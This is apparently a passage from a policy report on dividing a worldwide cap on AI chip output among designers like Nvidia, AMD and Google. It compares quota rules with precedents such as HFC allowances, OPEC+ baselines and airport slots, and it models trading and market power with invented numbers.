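Designers who expect quotas based on past output have a reason to make more chips during the base period, because each one earns them the right to make more later. To see how strong this incentive can be, suppose that in the invented market the base period is one year, the cap then lasts for five years, and AMD makes one unit more than it otherwise would.

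AMD's share rises from 10 out of 100 to 11 out of 101, and its yearly quota from 6 units to 6.53. Each unit of quota earns a margin of 40 under the cap, so the extra half-unit a year is worth about 107 over five years. The additional unit AMD made to raise its quota cost 10, so AMD would come out well ahead even if it threw that unit away.

Nvidia gains less from making one more unit. Its yearly quota rises by only 0.24, because the unit also increases total output, which dilutes the share of a company that already has most of it. That increase is worth about 48 over five years, still nearly five times what the unit costs to make. Averaging over three years cuts both gains to a third, to about 36 and, for Nvidia, 16, and making surplus chips would still be profitable.

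When all designers do this, their efforts mostly cancel out. If each raised its output by half, their shares and quotas would not change, but 50 extra units would exist, and their owners could use them for years. The cap would therefore have caused a surge in computing power shortly before it took effect.

Shortages would restrain the race. Nearly all of the world's HBM is already in use, so a company could raise its output quickly only by getting memory or wafers that would have gone to someone else. It would pay more for them because the added output would earn it a larger quota. TSMC and the memory makers would then collect part of the future scarcity rent before the cap started, and Nvidia, with its cash and supply contracts, would be best placed to outbid the others.

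Google can inflate its production record at a lower cost than a chip seller can, because it can install extra TPUs in its own data centres and get some use out of them at once. Amazon could do the same with Trainium. A chip seller has to find customers for its surplus chips or store them while they become outdated.

A regulator would struggle to prove that any of this had happened. The EPA could treat a doubling of HFC imports as suspicious because nothing like it had occurred in the previous decade. But AI chip output, measured in H100-equivalents, rose about 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, when there was no quota to gain. A designer that tripled its output before a cap could plausibly say it was meeting demand.

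The safest base period is one that ended before companies took a cap seriously. The EPA chose such a period by stopping at 2019. For AI chips, the right date is already debatable because detailed proposals that include production caps have been public since 2025, though they seem unlikely to have influenced anyone's orders so far. Governments could announce at the start of negotiations that no later output will count. But talks might last for years, and in an industry whose sales more than double every year, a base period that is safe from gaming will soon be badly out of date.

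### How Japan divided its car exports

Japan had to divide a similar cap in 1981, when it agreed under pressure from Washington to limit its exports of passenger cars to the United States to 1.68 million a year. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry divided the total among the carmakers largely according to their past exports, so Toyota and Nissan received the largest quotas. Companies that had only begun to build American sales, such as Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Suzuki, had little room to grow.

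The limit applied to cars shipped from Japan, so Japanese carmakers could avoid it by building cars in America. Honda, which was smaller than Toyota and Nissan but growing quickly, had already planned a car factory in Ohio and began production there in November 1982. Mazda, Mitsubishi, Subaru and Isuzu opened American plants later in the decade, some with partners. Carmakers also used their quotas for larger and better-equipped models, because an expensive car took up no more quota than a cheap one.

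If a quota counted chips, designers would respond in the same way, by making each chip larger. A growing carmaker could escape its quota by moving production to another country, but a worldwide cap on output would rule that out for chips. A growing designer would have to change the product instead, for example by selling chips that fell just outside the legal definition of an AI accelerator.

### The case for the formula

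A past-output quota would disturb the industry less than most other ways of dividing the same total. Designers sign supply contracts several years ahead, roughly in line with their current size. If each has to cut output by the same percentage, they can scale those contracts down together, and customers can stay with the chips their software runs on. The EPA valued this kind of continuity highly, arguing that companies could estimate their allowances in advance and decide early which products to make or import.

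The formula also uses facts that inspectors can check. Several companies hold records of past output, such as wafer orders, memory deliveries and invoices, so a designer would need help from its suppliers to falsify its figures. A quota based on expected growth would depend on forecasts, which every designer would have reason to exaggerate.

Large incumbents tend to accept such a rule. Two associations defended it in court, and a trade organisation whose members account for 70 percent of the American heating, cooling and refrigeration market by value supported leaving out 2020 and 2021, in comments cited by the EPA. This is good evidence that incumbents prefer older base years, but weaker evidence that they would welcome a cap, since Congress had already imposed this one and the companies were only arguing about how to divide it.

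### The case against it

The main objection is that the formula freezes market shares. This does limited harm in the refrigerant programme, because Congress wants HFCs phased down and companies can still grow by selling substitutes and recycled HFCs. The EPA expects them to do so, and it regards mergers and new business models as a normal part of the transition. AI accelerators have no comparable substitute outside the cap. A designer with a fixed quota could not win more customers by making a better chip, although it could charge more for the chips it was allowed to make.

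AI chips from different companies are also not interchangeable, whereas HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, is much the same whoever makes it. An H100-equivalent from Google differs from one from Nvidia in its software, memory and networking. If customers came to prefer Google's TPUs, a quota based on 2024 output would still reserve 65 percent of the world's output for Nvidia and 14 percent for Google.

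The largest producer would also receive the most scarcity rent. With a cap of ten million H100-equivalents and $8,000 of rent on each, Nvidia's 65 percent would be worth $52 billion a year before suppliers took their part. Nvidia would receive this because of its output in the base period, whatever it did afterwards. AMD might get a better return relative to its size, but only if it did not expect to grow much.

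A quota proportional to past output falls well short of making up for Google's losses as a chip user, so every version of the formula is unattractive to Google. Using 2025 instead of 2024 as the base year would raise Google's share by nearly half, which would help a great deal but might not cover those losses.

A poor choice of years would be hard to correct. The EPA chose its years under a tight deadline for a two-year period, then kept them for five more years, partly because companies had adapted to them. The same argument could be made again when the agency reviews the method for 2029. Some companies wanted the EPA to fix the formula until 2036, but it refused so that it could respond to market changes.

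Updating the base years would not solve the problem under a binding cap, because each designer's output would equal its quota and recalculating from recent output would produce the same shares. The shares would change only if some designers left their quotas unused or transferred them to others, as HFC companies may do with their allowances.

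## Larger quotas for growing and new designers

A formula based on past output would give Nvidia about 65 percent of the cap, even if its competitors later grew quickly. Governments could instead set quotas by what designers have booked for coming years, update the base period, or ask how many chips each designer needs. They could also give extra quota for efficient designs, guarantee every designer a minimum, or hold back part of the cap for newcomers. Most of these rules would reduce Nvidia's share, and companies could exploit any of them by inflating the new figures used to set quotas.

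### How fast Nvidia's competitors are growing

Google introduced two new TPUs in November 2026, making four in one year, and said that nearly 100 customers now use them, according to 郑 (2026), in *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？*, published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The customers include AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. The number of customers doesn't show how many chips they use, but Google's suppliers expect a lot of growth. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek, which now helps Google develop one of its TPUs, wants to win up to 20 percent of the custom accelerator market open to it by 2027. Analysts expect its revenue from these chips to rise from NT$69.9 billion in 2026 to NT$535 billion in 2027, according to Ansari (2026), in *MediaTek’s AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness*.

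Amazon told investors in spring 2026 that customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium. It also said they had reserved capacity on Trainium4 before the chip was available, according to a Morgan Stanley research note in *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026). Amazon mostly rents Trainium chips out, so the $225 billion represents future cloud revenue rather than chip sales.

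In October 2026 Microsoft launched the Maia 300 and said it would expand the Maia line to several gigawatts of data-centre capacity from 2027. But Chan and colleagues expected only about 171,000 Maia chips in 2026, against 9.6 million Nvidia GPUs. A quota based on 2026 output would therefore give Microsoft a very small share of the cap just as it starts to expand.

AMD began shipping Helios, its first complete rack of AI accelerators, in the second half of 2026, with Meta, OpenAI and Oracle among the customers. In November it forecast revenue growth of more than 80 percent in 2027. Nvidia has forecast 70 percent for roughly the same period, so AMD as a whole would gain little on Nvidia. Its accelerator business could gain much more, because AMD's total revenue also includes PC and games-console chips.

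The start-up Cerebras reported an adjusted profit for the third quarter of 2026 and signed Microsoft as a customer, according to 郑. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire wafer and uses neither HBM nor CoWoS, so several of the rules below would not cover it.

Nvidia's competitors may also benefit from Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive in November 2026. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals were winning customers before he left and that his departure will probably help them. Colette Kress, now interim chief executive, argued in August that Nvidia still has a huge market among governments, smaller cloud companies and other businesses that have no interest in designing chips.

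### Quotas based on booked capacity

Designers reserve packaging capacity a year or more ahead, so their bookings show growth that doesn't yet appear in their past output. If quotas were based on these bookings, a designer that had reserved 20 percent of the coming year's CoWoS wafers would get 20 percent of the cap. The regulator would need booking records from TSMC and other companies that do similar packaging, such as Amkor and ASE.

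These bookings are confidential, but bank analysts estimate them by asking suppliers. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports one forecast, in which AMD's share of CoWoS demand rises from about 9 percent in 2026 to 20 percent in 2027, while Nvidia's falls from 53.4 to 45.6 percent. Nvidia would still use 57 percent more wafers than in 2026, but its share would fall because total demand would nearly double to 2.7 million wafers.

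Digital Citizen does not name the analysts. The forecast probably comes from Morgan Stanley, because its 2026 figures for AMD (130,000 wafers, including 50,000 for server processors) match those of Chan and colleagues exactly. If so, the bank has lowered its estimate of Nvidia's 2026 share since their May note, which put it at 59 percent.

AMD's 20 percent is also misleading for a cap on accelerators. Of the 530,000 wafers forecast for AMD in 2027, about 270,000 are for Venice, a server processor, not an accelerator. The forecast also includes shipments of about 5 million of Nvidia's Vera server processors that year, which would take roughly 217,000 wafers at the 23 chips per wafer that Chan and colleagues assume. The last row of the table excludes both companies' server processors.

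| CoWoS wafers counted | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for four designers | 67% | 15% | 8% | 10% |
| 2026, accelerators only (May forecast) | 62% | 23% | 9% | 6% |
| 2026, all chips (May forecast) | 59% | 18% | 7% | 9% |
| 2026, all chips (later forecast) | 53% | no data | no data | 9% |
| 2027, all chips | 46% | no data | no data | 20% |
| 2027, without Venice and Vera | about 45% | no data | no data | about 12% |

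Under a cap of ten million H100-equivalents, Nvidia would get about 4.6 million if quotas were based on 2027 bookings for all chips, compared with 6.5 million if they were based on its 2025 output. At the scarcity rent of $8,000 per H100-equivalent used in the earlier illustration, the difference is worth about $15 billion a year. AMD would get 2 million if its server processors counted and 1.2 million if they did not, a difference worth over $6 billion a year.

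Under this rule, Nvidia could lose from the cap instead of gaining. In the invented market with a cap of 60 units, Nvidia would get 46 percent, or about 27 units, but it needs 30 to break even. AMD would get 12 units on the all-chips figure, which is enough even if it would otherwise have doubled its output. If server processors are excluded, AMD would get about 7 units, which is enough only if it had not expected to grow much.

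#### Forecasts and bookings both change

An earlier JPMorgan forecast, published by iTiger, put AMD's 2027 use at 120,000 CoWoS wafers, less than a quarter of the later figure. Server processors might explain some of the difference, but AMD's accelerators alone account for 260,000 wafers in the later forecast. JPMorgan also warned that technical problems, including the package's very large size, could delay AMD's new accelerator into 2027.

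Forecasts of the total have also changed, though by less. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected the world to need 1 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, with 60 percent going to Nvidia, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). By May 2026 the bank expected almost 1.5 million. Estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of 2027 range from 165,000 wafers in Chan and colleagues' note to 200,000 in another Morgan Stanley note, with the broker KGI (2026) estimating 170,000.

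A regulator would use bookings instead of forecasts, but designers can cancel bookings too. AMD and Broadcom once gave up CoWoS capacity because demand was weak, and Nvidia could then use it, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley TSMC's Customers Like AMD and Broadcom Are Releasing CoWoS-S Capacity*. If bookings determined quotas, designers would reserve far more than they needed and cancel once they had their quota. Reserving would also become easier as the shortage shrank. Investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) expected the CoWoS shortfall to halve in the second half of 2026.

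The regulator could count only bookings that a designer had paid for and could not cancel. That would stop most of the cheating, but Nvidia could outspend AMD on bookings. TSMC would also gain a lot of power, because it decides which bookings to accept. A rule meant to reduce Nvidia's share could have much the same effect as letting TSMC choose, with the added problem that TSMC's decisions in one year would fix the quotas for later years.

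Quotas based on booked CoWoS capacity would also exclude designers that do not use CoWoS, such as Cerebras. Counting wafers from the foundry would include Cerebras, but the regulator would then have to compare a Cerebras wafer, which becomes one huge processor, with an Nvidia wafer that yields a dozen processors.

### Updating the base period

Governments could update quotas regularly without relying on bookings. One update before the cap starts would be simple and would help Google in particular. In the table, Google's share of accelerator packaging rises from 15 percent in 2025 to 23 percent in 2026, although the two figures come from different analysts. Once the cap binds, output matches the quotas, so for later updates the regulator would need to measure what designers could have made or sold.

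OPEC has tried to do this for oil. Its members and their allies, together known as OPEC+, cut output from a baseline set for each country. A member that has invested in new wells since the baseline year must therefore leave more of its capacity idle than one that has not. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates held up a deal for about two weeks over this. Its baseline was its October 2018 output of about 3.2 million barrels a day, but it said it could pump about 3.8 million. The other members agreed to raise its baseline to 3.5 million starting in May 2022.

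Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait also got higher baselines in the deal that raised the UAE's. Similarly, if AMD persuaded governments to update its quota, it could expect Nvidia and Google to ask for increases too, and the cap could not accommodate them all.

Producers with shrinking output also object to their quotas. OPEC+ had outside consultants check how much Angola could produce and gave it a 2024 target of 1.11 million barrels a day. Angola wanted 1.18 million and left OPEC. A chip designer can't leave a worldwide cap, but its government can, and the US government might take Nvidia's side if an update cut Nvidia's quota.

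In November 2025 OPEC+ agreed on a regular method for setting members' baselines. Assessors would estimate each member's maximum sustainable capacity during 2026, and the group would use the results for 2027. This rewards members for being able to produce more, whether or not their quotas let them, so they have a reason to spend money on capacity they may never use. OPEC's earlier experience shows the risk of relying on numbers that producers report themselves. In the second half of the 1980s, when members were discussing reserves as a basis for quotas, several raised their official oil reserves enormously without announcing comparable discoveries.

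This method would be hard to copy for chips, because a designer has no equivalent of a well to inspect. AMD can make only as many accelerators as TSMC and the memory makers agree to supply. An assessor could look at the orders AMD turned down, but these could overstate demand, because buyers facing a shortage often order the same chips from several suppliers, and AMD could encourage friendly customers to place orders they knew it could not fill. Prices would be better evidence. If buyers paid much more for a TPU than for an AMD chip of the same speed, the regulator could move some quota to Google. But that adjustment would penalise cheap chips, and Google could charge outside customers more for a few TPUs to win quota for the many it keeps.

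### Quotas based on projected need

A regulator could also ask each designer how many chips it needs next year and check the answer. The EPA does this for a few users of HFCs. Congress named six uses that must get all the HFCs they need, including asthma inhalers, military equipment and semiconductor etching. Intel, Samsung and Micron have allowances under this rule.

According to the EPA's *Allowance Allocation Methodology for 2022*, the agency collected invoices and shipping records for 2018 to 2020 and calculated how fast each company's purchases had grown and the average growth rate for its type of use. It then applied the higher rate for two years. If a company bought 100 tonnes in 2020 and its purchases had grown by 10 percent a year while the average for its type of use was 20 percent, it got 100 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 144 tonnes. A company could ask for more if it was opening a new factory,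 and the EPA accepted building permits and even news articles as evidence.

The same formula would give Google a large share of an AI chip cap. Between 2024 and 2025 Nvidia grew at the same rate as the industry, while Google's share rose from 14 to 21 percent, a factor of 1.5. If Google outgrew the industry by that factor each year for two years, and everyone else grew at the industry's rate, its projected need would be 2.25 times what it would be at the industry's rate. After scaling all the projections down to fit the cap, Google would have about 37 percent, Nvidia 52 percent and AMD 4 percent. The formula would carry the benefit of one very good year forward, and one such year is a poor reason to give a company an extra sixth of the world's supply.

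The method worked for HFCs partly because it covered only a small share of the cap. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* shows that allowances for the six uses came to about 2 percent of the 2022 consumption cap, and the EPA set them aside before dividing the rest. Governments couldn't do that for all accelerators, since the designers' combined needs would exceed the cap, but they could do it for a few priority buyers. The US Department of Defense alone received 39 percent of the HFC allowances for special uses, so armed forces would probably ask for the same priority with chips.

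#### Drug quotas

Each year the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a national production quota for each of the most tightly controlled drugs, based on how much it estimates the country will need for medicine, research and exports. Manufacturers then apply for individual quotas, and the DEA considers their past sales, stocks and expected orders. A company that has never made the drug can qualify on its expected sales, so the system is more open to newcomers than the past-output formula.

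The DEA's quotas for stimulants used to treat attention disorders show that some companies can leave quota unused while patients go without medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a shortage of Adderall in October 2022. In August 2023 the FDA and DEA said that makers of amphetamine medicines had sold only about 70 percent of their quota for 2022 and could have made about a billion more doses. Hoarding was not the only possible cause, because manufacturers had other problems, such as too few workers and the way quota was divided among firms. In September 2024 the DEA raised the national quota for lisdexamfetamine, another of these stimulants, by about 24 percent after the FDA asked it to.

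For chips, a regulator would at least need the power to take back unused quota during the year. But the DEA's quotas also have a different purpose. The agency tries to set the total equal to legitimate need, and it can raise the total if its estimate was too low. An AI chip cap would deliberately set the total below demand. Every designer could then prove that it needed more, so the regulator could not decide who should go short by measuring need.

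The need for chips is also mainly the buyer's rather than the designer's. If OpenAI has permits for a new data centre, they show that it wants computing power, but not whether Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom should design the chips. All three could cite the same building as evidence that they need a larger quota. The regulator would have to match each request to a signed order from one customer, and customers would then decide which designers grew.

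### More quota for more computing per wafer

Governments might want to reward designers that get more computing out of scarce silicon. They could multiply each designer's past output by its efficiency, measured in H100-equivalents per wafer and divided by the industry average. A limit on wafers already rewards efficient designers without a bonus.

The data for such a bonus are poor. Chan and colleagues' assumptions allow a rough comparison of three chips.

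| Chip | H100-equivalents per CoWoS wafer | H100-equivalents per logic wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | 37 | 35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 35 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 27 | 36 |

The H200, the oldest of the three, ranks last by packaging and first by logic silicon. The logic figure depends on how many pieces of silicon work. The B300 gets more computing from each square millimetre than the H200, but the note implies that Nvidia gets only about 25 usable pieces from each B300 wafer, compared with about 36 from each H200 wafer. Estimates for newer chips differ even more. The note implies nearly 13 Rubin GPUs per wafer, while the SemiAnalysis figures mentioned earlier imply about six, perhaps because SemiAnalysis counts more of the silicon in each package. Epoch AI uses ranges for the share of pieces that work, and TSMC keeps the actual rates secret.

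Even with perfect data, the bonus would not change companies' shares much. If Google were 11 percent more efficient than everyone else, its share would rise from 21 to about 23 percent. Google and AMD could gain more in years when they adopted a better manufacturing process before Nvidia, but Nvidia could catch up with its next chip. A designer could also improve its score cheaply by adding 8-bit speed that its customers did not need.

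The bigger objection is that if the cap limits wafers or packaging, rewarding efficiency lets the world's computing power grow faster, which the cap's supporters want to prevent. The MIRI draft treaty even restricts research into more efficient chips. If the cap counts H100-equivalents, more efficient designs can't increase total computing power, and designers already have a reason to save silicon because they pay for it. The bonus therefore suits governments that worry more about cost or energy than about how much computing power AI developers have.

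### A minimum for every designer

Any proportional rule might give a small designer too little quota to stay in business. The American HFC programme had no minimum in its first year, and eight of the 40 companies that received consumption allowances from the general pool got less than the 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent that the EPA allowed each newcomer. One of the eight, an offshore drilling company, got about 17 tonnes.

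For chips, the minimum should depend on how many a designer has to sell to pay for its design:

minimum volume = cost of the design / margin per chip

Designing a chip for a leading manufacturing process can cost several hundred million dollars, including engineers, software, test chips and the masks that print the circuits. If a design costs $500 million, a designer earning the $20,000 margin per chip used earlier has to sell 25,000 chips to recover that. A start-up that has to offer low prices to win its first customers might earn only $5,000 per chip and would need to sell 100,000. The cap would help by raising margins. If the start-up's margin rose by $8,000, to $13,000, it would need to sell only about 38,000.

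A company that uses its own chips recovers the design cost through savings instead. If Microsoft saved $5,000 on every Maia it used in place of a GPU, it would have to make 100,000 to recover that cost. Chan and colleagues forecast 116,000 Maia 200s and 55,000 Maia 300s in 2026, so each design seems to be near or below that level, and Microsoft might stop making them if its output were cut by 40 percent. Google could absorb the same cut far more easily, because it would spread its design costs over millions of TPUs.

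A designer has to sell most of these volumes within about two years, because competitors release better chips quickly. A minimum quota of 25,000 chips a year would let a designer with a margin of $10,000 per chip recover $500 million in that time. If 20 designers claimed the minimum, they would use 500,000 chips, or 5 percent of a cap of ten million. Nvidia would give up most of those chips, but its share of the cap would fall only from 65 to about 62 percent.

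The minimum would attract anyone who could present a chip. Ten companies with weak products could each claim 25,000 and earn scarcity rent on chips that customers would not have bought in an open market. Large designers could also split themselves up to claim more than one minimum. The regulator would have to treat companies under common control as one and require a working product that outside customers had tested. It would need to know each designer's owners, development costs and actual sales, and this paperwork would be harder for start-ups than for Nvidia.

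A fixed minimum could also discourage growth. A designer whose proportional quota was 20,000 chips would get 25,000 anyway, so raising its sales by a fifth would not increase its quota. The regulator could reduce the problem by giving every designer the same basic amount and dividing the rest by past output, but Nvidia would then also get 25,000 chips it does not need.

### A reserve for new entrants

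A company with no chip on the market has no past output and may have no bookings. Governments could reserve part of the cap for such companies, as the EPA did when it capped HFCs.

#### The HFC newcomer pool

EPA (2021) worried that giving free allowances to established HFC importers would keep others out of the market. It set aside 7.5 million of the 273.5 million consumption allowances for 2022, just under 3 percent. These went first to users with special needs and importers the agency had overlooked. New importers shared what was left, up to 200,000 each, which is 0.07 percent of the total. The agency based that limit on how much the typical new importer had brought in between 2017 and 2019. It set aside none for companies that wanted to start producing HFCs, because it did not want anyone to build new plants for a product it was phasing down.

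To qualify, a company could not share owners or have family ties with an existing allowance holder, or have had corporate ties to one in the past five years. The EPA added the five-year rule after a commenter warned that established firms could spin off a company and later buy it back. Applicants also had to name a foreign exporter and submit an import plan.

Forty-five companies applied as newcomers. The EPA refused seven and gave the other 38 about 6.7 million allowances, or 2.5 percent of the total (EPA 2022). Twenty-seven of the 38 received the full 200,000 allowances each. The seven had sent incomplete applications, were not new, or had ties to existing holders. One of them, ComStar, already had 373,000 allowances as an established importer. The EPA refused another, New Era Group, citing the tests for new importing and for shared ownership and family ties. New Era was still contesting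 that decision at the Supreme Court in March 2026.

These checks caught some applicants, but they could not show whether the others would become real competitors. The EPA did not reduce the 2023 allowances of newcomers that had left some of their first ones unused. To stop companies from applying just to resell allowances, it barred newcomers from selling theirs, but only until 2024. Compliance was not obviously worse among newcomers. The EPA penalised one of them, USSC Acquisition Corp, for importing 2.3 tonnes without allowances (EPA 2024), while the established importer Tulstar had imported 31,000 tonnes without them.

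The European Union had more trouble. It reserved 11 percent of its HFC quota for newcomers and divided that share among all applicants, so one owner could get more by registering several companies. The number of applicants grew rapidly. In 2019 the EU began treating companies with the same beneficial owner as one applicant, and a 2024 law added a fee and required experience in the trade.

#### Airport slots

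At crowded airports, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to take off or land at a particular time. Under EU rules, an airline that uses a slot at least 80 percent of the time keeps it for the next season. Slots that airlines give up go into a pool, and newcomers get first claim on half of it.

Newcomers get half of a pool that is small at airports such as Heathrow, where airlines rarely give up good slots, and the times available are often poor. The EU also long defined a newcomer as an airline that would hold fewer than five slots a day at the airport. A return flight uses two slots, one to land and one to take off, so the status covered about two return flights a day. An airline that wanted to grow beyond that had to compete with everyone else. An AI chip reserve filled only with unused quota would be even smaller, because scarcity rent would give designers a strong reason to use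 theirs.

In 1986 the United States took about 5 percent of the slots at four busy airports from established airlines and distributed them by lottery to airlines that had few or none there. The lottery gave the newcomers too few flights to compete. Many of the winners later went out of business or merged with larger airlines, and the established airlines' control of the slots increased.

The 80 percent rule has also caused waste. During the pandemic, some airlines flew almost empty aircraft to keep their slots until regulators relaxed the rule. Under a similar rule, a chip designer might make chips that nobody wanted in order to keep its quota. It would have chips left to sell afterwards, but making them would use up part of the cap that other companies needed.

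#### A reserve for AI chips

If governments copied the EPA's figures, newcomers would get 2.5 percent of the cap, or 250,000 chips out of ten million. Split equally among 38 companies, that is about 6,600 each. Even with a margin of $28,000 on every chip, a company would earn about $184 million a year and need nearly three years to recover the $500 million cost of a design. HFC importers could manage with small allowances because they buy an existing product and have little to develop.

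A chip reserve should therefore go to a few companies. The same 250,000 chips would give ten designers 25,000 each, enough to recover the cost of a design in a year at a margin of $20,000 per chip. A lottery to choose the ten would be hard to manipulate, but it might pick companies whose chips don't work. A panel of experts could judge the designs, though its members might be too close to established firms. The regulator could also wait to grant quotas until a company had a working test chip and an order from a customer. That would screen out most shell companies, but start-ups would have to raise much of the money before they knew whether they had a quota.

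The definition of a newcomer would matter just as much. The EPA considered limiting its pool to small businesses but decided against it, so Advance Auto Parts, a large chain of car-parts shops, received allowances alongside much smaller firms. Under the same rule, OpenAI would qualify based on its 2025 output and could use the whole reserve. A limit for each company would prevent that, but 25,000 chips would make little difference to OpenAI.

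An ownership test like the EPA's could exclude many of the strongest applicants. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee obligations connected with OpenAI's leases, and Groq has licensed technology to Nvidia. If regulators ignored such ties, Nvidia could support a newcomer and influence how the newcomer used its quota. If they counted every tie from the past five years, start-ups would have to choose between the reserve and investment from the companies best able to fund them. Governments could exclude an applicant only if another company controlled it or its chip sales, which would allow a minority investment but not an exclusive purchase agreement.

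Newcomers would also need a way to grow. For 2024 to 2028, EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons Allowance Allocation Methodology for 2024 and Later Years* (2023) gave the newcomers of 2022 an invented import history, so that their allowances fell in the same proportion as everyone else's. It rejected a request to keep their allowances at the old level, because their share of the lower cap would then have risen to at least 3.5 percent. This equal treatment kept the newcomers small. A chip start-up treated the same way would have its quota of 25,000 chips and could get no more for free, even if its design turned out to be better than Nvidia's. A reserve could instead let successful newcomers apply again for larger quotas, with the established designers giving up a little more of the cap each year.

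## Auctioning and trading quotas

No regulator can know whose chips buyers will want in three years, so any fixed split of the cap will eventually match demand poorly. Governments could let designers correct the split by trading quota, or they could auction the whole cap instead of giving any quota away. Either way, quota would tend to go to the designers that could earn the most from it, unless one of them, most likely Nvidia, was large enough to control the price.

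### Why the first split may not matter

Suppose Nvidia could earn $28,000 by making one more H100-equivalent and AMD could earn $20,000. If AMD holds the quota for that unit, it can sell the quota to Nvidia for $24,000 and both companies gain. If Nvidia holds the quota from the start, it will keep it, because AMD would pay at most $20,000. Nvidia makes the chip in both cases, and the initial allocation only determines whether it pays AMD $24,000.

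The economist David Montgomery proved in 1972 that this holds for a whole market in pollution permits, provided no company is large enough to influence the price. Resources' *Economics and Politics in California* explains that the first allocation then changes neither total emissions nor which companies reduce theirs. If the same were true of AI chips, companies would make the same chips whether the base year was 2024 or 2025. The choice would still move billions of dollars a year between Google and AMD, so they would fight over it just as hard.

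### Results in real permit markets

In *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011), Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins found support for Montgomery's result in some permit markets but not in all. They write that, in theory, the result can fail if a trader has power over the price, arranging trades costs money, companies don't minimise their costs, or allocations depend on what a company does later. The last problem would affect any chip quota that governments update based on recent output. AMD would hesitate to sell quota this year if making fewer chips meant a smaller quota next year.

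The American market in sulfur dioxide permits is an encouraging case. Four companies received 43 percent of the permits for 1995 to 1999, but *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009) reports two studies that found no sign of manipulation. The four companies bought permits heavily from 2000 onwards. This is good evidence but not a formal test, because neither study compared permit prices with the companies' actual costs.

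California's market in nitrogen oxide permits worked less well. Power companies held nearly a quarter of the permits, and prices varied a lot from one trade to the next. Montero cites research that found generators used expensive permits in 2000 and 2001 to justify higher bids in the electricity market. On the Fox River in Wisconsin, where only a few mills and treatment plants could trade water pollution rights, there is a record of just one trade.

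A chip quota market would have perhaps a dozen serious traders, and Nvidia alone would hold about 65 percent of the quota if governments divided it by 2025 output. The market would be much more concentrated than the one for sulfur dioxide allowances ever was.

### When one designer is very large

Hahn (1981, published as an article in 1984) modeled a permit market in which one trader is large and all the others are small. The traders are polluters, which save clean-up costs by holding permits. For chip designers, we can replace that saving with the profit on one more chip.

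The small designers take the price of quota, P, as given. Each buys quota until its profit on one more chip falls to P, so they use less when the price is higher. Nvidia knows this. It starts with a quota of *a* units and chooses how many, *q*, to use itself. The price then adjusts until the small designers use the rest of the cap. Let V be Nvidia's profit on one more chip before the cost of quota, and let *k* be the number of units by which the small designers cut their use when the price rises by 1. Nvidia does best when:

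V − P = (q − a) / k

If Nvidia uses exactly the quota it received, the right-hand side is zero, and an extra unit of quota is worth the same to every company. If it received more than it uses, V is below P. Nvidia then makes some chips that earn it less than a rival would pay for the quota, because selling another unit of quota would lower the price of all the units it sells. If it received less than it uses, V is above P, because Nvidia stops buying quota early to keep the price down.

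In this example with invented numbers, the cap is 60 chips. Nvidia earns a profit of 80 on its first chip and 1 less on each further chip. One rival earns 60 on its first chip, and its profit falls at the same rate. In a competitive quota market, Nvidia would use quota for 40 chips and the rival for 20, and quota would cost 40 per chip.

| Nvidia's first quota | Competitive trade | Nvidia's best trade | Quota price | Nvidia's output | Rival's output |
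|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | sells 15 | sells 10 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| 40 | none | none | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 25 | buys 15 | buys 10 | 35 | 35 | 25 |

With a first quota of 55, Nvidia gains 37.5 by holding back and the rival loses 62.5. Their combined profit falls by 25, which is less than 1 percent of the total and much less than the rival's loss.

Hahn points out that a large company does not necessarily have power in such a market, because its effect on the price depends on how much it buys or sells. A quota based on past output would leave Nvidia close to the amount it wants to use, at least at first, but it could gain power over the price later if demand shifted. Suppose Nvidia's quota is 40 and the two companies swap places, so that the rival now earns 80 on its first chip and Nvidia 60. A competitive market would move 20 units to the rival, but Nvidia would sell only about 13. The rival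 would still do much better than under a ban on trading, which would leave it with 20 units instead of the 40 it would have in a competitive market.

The model fits a group of small designers better than Google, because Google would bargain. Hahn found no clear prediction for a large seller facing a large buyer. Montero is also dissatisfied with models that include several large traders, partly because some of them allow many different outcomes.

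### Buying quota to weaken a rival

In Hahn's model, the large company cares only about the price of permits. But Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can also profit by raising its competitors' costs, and Misiolek and Elder (1989) applied this idea to permits in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*. A dominant company may buy more permits, or sell fewer, than Hahn's model predicts, because its competitors can't use the permits it holds. If Nvidia were a buyer, this motive would work against its wish to keep the permit price down, and the two might partly cancel out. If it were a seller, wanting a high permit price and wanting to raise competitors' costs would both lead it to sell too few.

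Nvidia could buy quota and leave it unused, which would reduce the world's supply of chips and raise their price. Under a tight cap, this would not be profitable. In the invented market from earlier sections, where a cap of 60 units raises the price of a chip to 50, each idle unit would raise that price by another 0.5. Even a company that held the entire cap would gain only about 30 on its other chips and give up a margin of 40 on the idle one. Under a looser cap of 80 units, such a company would gain about 40 and lose only 30, so it would leave some quota idle.

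Buying quota and using it is a more realistic way to harm a rival. In the earlier case of Nvidia and one rival, suppose Nvidia gets 40 units free and governments auction the other 20 each year. The rival would normally win all 20 at 40 each. Nvidia could bid the price up to 50, take 10 units and leave the rival with 10. It would pay 500 for quota that earns it only 350, a loss of 150.

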